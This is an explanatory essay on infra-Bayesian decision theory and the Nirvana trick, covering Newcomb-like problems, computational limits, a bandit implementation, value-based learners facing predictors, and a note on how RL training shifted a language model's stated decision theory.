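The agent in these calculations compares every policy it could follow, judging each by its worst case. Few people or learning programs decide this way. The trick could therefore be mathematically sound and still have little to do with any agent that exists or that someone could build.

### Planning for something other than the worst case

The reversed trick, which pairs best-case planning with an imaginary hell, came up in the discussion under Kosoy and Appel's introductory post. One reader suspected that the original trick would fail under any rule other than worst-case planning. Another saw no reason that an agent must plan for the worst, and proposed the reversed version. Kosoy agreed that it gives the same choice in Newcomb's problem. Appel at first misread the proposal as combining infinite punishment with worst-case planning, and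 warned against that.

There are four combinations:

| The agent plans for | A wrong guess brings | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| the worst case | infinite reward | \$1,000,000 | \$1,000 |
| the worst case | infinite punishment | –∞ | –∞ |
| the best case | infinite punishment | \$1,000,000 | \$1,000 |
| the best case | infinite reward | ∞ | ∞ |

The trick works only if the planning rule ignores the imaginary outcome. A Bayesian agent includes that outcome in its average, so it can't simply borrow the trick. Suppose a predictor pays 0.6 to agents that go left and 0.5 to agents that go right if it predicted them correctly, and a wrong prediction leads to Nirvana, which is worth 1. An averaging agent that thinks there is a 60% chance the predictor guessed "left" values going left at $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times1=0.76$ and going right at $0.4\times0.5+0.6\times1=0.80$.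 It goes right, which really pays less, because it thinks the predictor is less likely to expect that, making Nirvana more likely.

Someone else asked about a deity that picks the median world instead of the worst one. In ten rounds of Newcomb's problem, with policies that ignore the past, 1,023 of the 1,024 hard-coded policies differ from the agent's own and so lead to Nirvana at some point. In the infinite version, every policy therefore has a median value of infinity.

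But *minimax regret*, a pessimistic rule Kosoy mentioned, also works in place of maximin. Under this rule, the agent finds how far each policy falls short of the best policy for each environment, then picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Without Nirvana, the agent takes both boxes, since that is the better action whether the opaque box is full or empty. If Nirvana is worth 1, the best policy for either environment is the one that contradicts the guess. Taking one box then falls short by at most 0.001 and taking both by up to 0.999, so the agent takes one box.

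Kosoy remarked that minimax regret reduces to ordinary maximin if hypotheses may depend on the utility function. One way is to add a constant to the values in each environment so that the best policy there has value 1. A policy's worst-case value is then 1 minus its largest regret, so maximin picks the same policy as minimax regret.

Her reason for planning for the worst is that best-case planning gives no comparable guarantee about the reward an agent will really get. She also reported an unpublished theorem, according to which practically any guarantee has an infra-Bayesian form. Take a series of requirements on the policy, each stricter than the one before:

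$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,e}[U]\ \ge\ g_n(e)\quad\text{for every environment } e,$$

where $g_n$ increases with $n$. Under mild assumptions, maximising the worst case under some infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the same as meeting the requirement for the highest possible $n$.

For example, let requirement $n$ demand a utility of at least $0.1n$ in one environment and $0.05n$ in another. Policy A earns 0.6 and 0.2, so it meets the requirements up to 4. Policy B earns 0.35 and 0.3, so it meets them only up to 3. Plain maximin selects B, because B's worst case is 0.3 and A's is 0.2. If we multiply utilities in the first environment by a weight of one half, the worst cases become 0.2 for A and 0.175 for B, so maximin selects A, the policy that meets the higher requirement. This argument won't persuade someone who doesn't want a guarantee, and the general theorem is still a claim because Kosoy hasn't published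 a proof.

The reader who proposed the mirror image also doubted that literal worst-case reasoning resembles human caution. Kosoy thought the two might be closer than they look. Suppose an agent has 50 cents and can bet any part of it at even odds on whether a bit will be 0 or 1. If its hypothesis is an ordinary set of distributions, it does best to bet everything or nothing. But the weighted measures of the full theory allow something in between. With a weight of 3 on the outcome 0 and a weight of 1 on the outcome 1, betting $x$ dollars on 1 is worth

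$$\min\big(3(\tfrac12-x),\ \tfrac12+x\big),$$

which is highest at $x=\tfrac14$. The agent bets half its money, as a moderately cautious person might. The reader wasn't satisfied, and asked what aspect of reality determines the weights. Kosoy answered that they let the guaranteed utility vary with the true distribution. That explains what the weights mean, but not how an agent should come by them.

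She also pointed out that a maximin agent can behave like a Bayesian. If the agent has random bits that Murphy can't predict, its choice is part of an equilibrium in a game against Murphy, so it is a best response to some fixed mixture of environments. In Newcomb's problem with a Nirvana of 1, that mixture assigns the guess "one box" a probability of about 99.9%. But a Bayesian with this prior values both actions equally, at about 0.999, so the prior alone doesn't favor taking one box.

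### Evidential reasoning in disguise

A reader of one introduction to infra-Bayesianism objected that the trick is just evidential reasoning. The introduction's author agreed that this is true for Newcomb's problem, but the two approaches differ in counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail.

These differences come from when the agent chooses and have little to do with Nirvana. An evidential reasoner could also choose a whole policy before observing anything. It would then refuse blackmail, because a policy of refusing gives it no evidence about termites, and it would pay in counterfactual mugging. A better version of the objection is therefore that the trick is evidential reasoning about policies instead of actions.

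Even that version doesn't hold everywhere. Consider transparent Newcomb with a perfect Omega that looks at what the agent would do with a full box. An evidential reasoner would do better here than the agent with the trick, because it treats "my policy is to take only a full box" as excellent news and expects \$100, while the agent with the trick expects \$1.

The trick and evidential reasoning also give different answers in the smoking lesion, a standard problem in decision theory. Smoking is harmless in this problem, but a gene causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. A policy of smoking is evidence of the gene, so in the usual account an evidential reasoner abstains, even when it chooses in advance. To apply the trick, someone first has to specify how the world responds to each policy, and the trick acts only on correlations that this specification attributes to the policy. Here the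 chance of having the gene is the same for every policy, so every hard-coded policy comes with the same chance of cancer, and an agent that enjoys smoking smokes.

Daniel Filan raised a different worry after interviewing Kosoy on AXRP. Kosoy had told him that infra-Bayesianism solves a very large class of the problems behind updateless decision theory. Filan wrote that a theory limited to pseudocausal problems seems to account for the statistics of an environment but not its internals. He guessed that progress on transparent Newcomb would need the right kind of *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows, such as the output of a program.

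Kosoy disagreed, arguing that the structure of an infra-Bayesian hypothesis reflects the structure of the problem. She expected the number of observations an agent needs to depend on the problem's complexity, and to be far smaller than for trial and error that treats the world as a black box. Filan then narrowed his complaint. The failure on transparent Newcomb suggested to him that the theory is about which actions look good across a probability distribution, when it should be about what logically causes a program to succeed. Kosoy granted "some truth in that", since an agent has to be able to learn its beliefs and can't be given them in advance as a system of logical relationships.

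Statistics can reveal more of the logical structure than Filan's worry suggests. Suppose one Omega simulates the agent, while another predicts from shoe colour, because people in brown shoes usually take one box. An agent in brown shoes that always takes one box finds that box full with either Omega. But if it plays repeatedly, it can tell the two apart by taking both boxes once, because only the simulating Omega will leave the box empty in that round.

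The same is true of the transparent problem. An agent that switched to taking only a full box would start to see full boxes, so its observations do contain the answer. The trick loses that information because it replaces Omega's response to a policy with an environment's response to actions.

### Too many policies to list

The trick requires one environment for each deterministic policy, and no physical agent could store them all. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions with two actions each, and sees one of two observations between each decision and the next. There is 1 possible situation at the first decision, 2 at the second, 4 at the third, and so on up to 512 at the tenth, for a total of 1,023. The agent therefore has $2^{1023}$ policies, about $9\times10^{307}$, even if we ignore what it would do after actions it never takes.

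An ordinary planner has the same number of policies but doesn't list them. If the world has 20 visible states, the planner can work backwards from the last decision, and it needs only $10\times20\times2=400$ action values. Can Murphy's guesses take a similarly compact form?

Murphy has to guess only a few actions if Omega's behavior depends on only a few of the agent's decisions. When Omega considers what the agent would do in 3 of the 1,023 situations, Murphy has to guess 3 actions, which gives 8 possible guesses. The agent goes to Nirvana if it contradicts the guess in one of those 3 situations, whatever it does in the others. Every policy has the same worst case as it would if Murphy guessed the actions in all 1,023 situations. The models in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* save space in a related way, by keeping only the current round's guess in the hidden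 state.

But suppose Omega fills a box if the agent would go left in *most* of the 1,023 situations. Murphy then needs the full list again, with a guess for every situation, so that the agent's actions can contradict it. The agent acts only ten times, and no ten actions can contradict a guess of just "mostly left" or "mostly right".

Limiting the agent also helps, because the set needs an environment only for each policy the agent can follow. An agent that remembers only the latest observation has 3 situations to plan for, including the start, and so has 8 policies. If it remembers the last two, it has 7 situations and 128 policies.

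*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) uses an even smaller description. (CDT is causal decision theory, which judges an action only by its effects.) In that paper, the agent's policy is a single probability distribution over actions, which can't vary with the state. The world contains *dependants*, such as predictors or other agents, and a function $\mathbf F$ turns the agent's policy into a policy for each of them:

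$$\pi_j=F_j(\pi_0).$$

With two actions, the agent's policy is one number $p$, the probability that it takes the first action. A dependant that copies the agent's action with a 1% error rate takes the first action with probability $F(p)=0.99p+0.01(1-p)$. This description is compact because it keeps the policy as an input, which the Nirvana trick was meant to remove.

Planning is hard even with a short list of guesses, because the agent can't see Murphy's guess and so has to plan with a hidden state. Kosoy notes that this is PSPACE-hard even in ordinary POMDPs, so nobody knows an efficient general method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Counterfactual mugging requires the infra-Bayesian version of the problem. Before her 2024 paper on bandits came out, Kosoy wrote that nobody had yet proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for that version, although she thought one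 very likely exists. She thinks an algorithm that tries out whole policies, though easy to construct, misses the point because the agent should exploit regularities in the world.

Bounded agents may also need a less demanding way to update. Kosoy suspects that an agent could forget everything except the current state and lose only a little utility, as long as it can always get from any state to any other. In the same discussion, a reader questioned whether an agent should have to stick to its original plans, since people usually don't. Kosoy replied that boundedly rational agents can stick to theirs, depending on how bounded they are. The trick's answer to counterfactual mugging relies on agents sticking to their plans, so it describes some possible agents better than it describes people.

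### An infra-Bayesian program without Nirvana

Aryal and colleagues present their 2026 program as the first proof-of-concept implementation of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning for problems without states. The agent keeps a set of weighted measures and a grid of candidate policies. At each step it computes every candidate's worst-case value, picks the policy with the highest, draws an action from it and updates its measures. To save memory, the program stores only the extreme points of each set. It also reduces each lever's history to two numbers, its pulls and rewards so far.

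The predictor reads the agent's real policy, so Nirvana plays no part. In the payoff table for Newcomb's problem, the two cells where the trick would put it hold \$0 and \$11. If the agent takes one box with probability $p$ and the predictor's accuracy is $\alpha$, the predictor expects one box with probability $p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)$, and the policy is worth

$$10\big[p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)\big]+(1-p)$$

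dollars. At an accuracy of 90%, always taking one box is worth \$9 and always taking both is worth \$2.

Aryal and colleagues write that their agent takes one box for the correct reason, unlike an evidential reasoner, who gets the causal structure wrong. Their experiment can't show this, because an evidential reasoner who knows the predictor's accuracy would compute the same \$9 and \$2. The agent also knows the payoffs and the accuracy, so worst-case planning makes no difference here.

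The other experiments test worst-case planning without predictors. In four ordinary two-lever problems, an infra-Bayesian agent with a single measure behaved exactly like a Bayesian one, as it should. In another problem, one lever gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities could change unpredictably at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second lever, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in this test was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, so some chose the first lever. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would have chosen the second.

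Their most informative test adds a trap. One lever pays with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent has none and plans for the worse possibility. These are the total regrets, with Bayesian agents that always take the action they currently think best:

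| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, no better than one with the right prior, and, because of its caution, much worse than a Bayesian in safe worlds. An agent would accumulate a regret of 39.6 by pulling the worse lever 99 times, at 0.4 per pull. Aryal and colleagues also say that their regret bounds are still linear, which means they don't rule out losing a constant amount per round forever.

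### How existing learners respond to predictors

Most reinforcement learners in use don't plan over policies. Many are *value-based*, meaning they estimate how much reward each action brings in each state and choose the action with the highest estimate more and more often. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied such learners in *Newcomblike decision processes*, which are MDPs where the next state and the reward may depend on the agent's policy as well as its action.

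In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability $p$, the same probability with which the agent takes only that box. The opaque box is worth 10 when full, and the transparent one is worth 5. Taking one box brings $10p$ on average and taking both brings $10p+5$. Whatever the agent's current policy, taking both looks better by 5, so the learner does it more and more often. But the policy as a whole earns $5+5p$ on average, which falls from 10 to 5 as $p$ falls from 1 to 0.

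Bell and colleagues prove more generally that if a value-based learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, every action it still takes must be the best available given that policy. They call such policies *strongly ratifiable*, and taking both boxes is the only one here. A learner that stops exploring can, by luck, get stuck on taking one box because it no longer finds out that taking both pays more.

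Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate can't do this, so it keeps switching between the cities. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which even learners whose choice probabilities change more gradually with their estimates don't settle. The only policy they could settle on is to choose each action equally often, and small deviations from it tend to grow.

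Kosoy's statement that a classical learner does succeed in the original Newcomb problem seems to contradict this, but it assumes a different predictor. If Omega foresees the action itself, a learner that takes one box always finds it full, and an ordinary environment can reproduce the payoffs. Bell and colleagues say the same in a footnote, but they think a predictor that knows only the action probabilities is more realistic for AI. A program can behave pseudo-randomly while someone with its source code knows how often it will take each action.

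Bell and colleagues give the practical example of a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which, so they treat the car the same on both kinds of days, and careful driving looks better because it causes fewer accidents. Once many such cars are on the road and everyone knows they are careful, other drivers cut them off. The cars become slower and lose part of the safety benefit. The researchers cite reports of people bullying timid self-driving cars in this way. They expect most real situations to be only partly Newcomblike, so they think it is more promising to find and correct the failures of value-based learners than to start from scratch.

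More recent evidence comes from language models. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note, describes training the model Kimi K2.6 on games against copies of itself. If both copies cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. A copy that defects against a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. The training reinforced answers that scored above the average for their group of answers.

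If a share $c$ of the answers cooperate, a cooperating answer scores about $2c-1$ and a defecting one about $2c$. Defecting always scores 1 point more, so training reinforces it, even though the group's average falls from 1 to 0 as cooperation disappears. This is the same mistake as in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem. An agent using the Nirvana trick would cooperate, because Murphy has to guess its policy correctly, so cooperating scores 1 and defecting scores 0.

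The training also changed what Kimi said about decision theory. When asked directly, Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. On a benchmark of 130 questions, 24 of its answers switched from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 switched the other way. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating with a copy is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 attempts.

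The training in the note was designed to produce the effect with few resources, and according to the note, real models are very unlikely to train on games this close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. Other training with several agents might have a similar but probably weaker effect, and developers might easily override it with further training. The note also reports that two other models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were asked which decision theory they prefer, and both chose functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, in 100 out of 100 attempts. But a model can endorse a theory without using anything like it to choose its actions.
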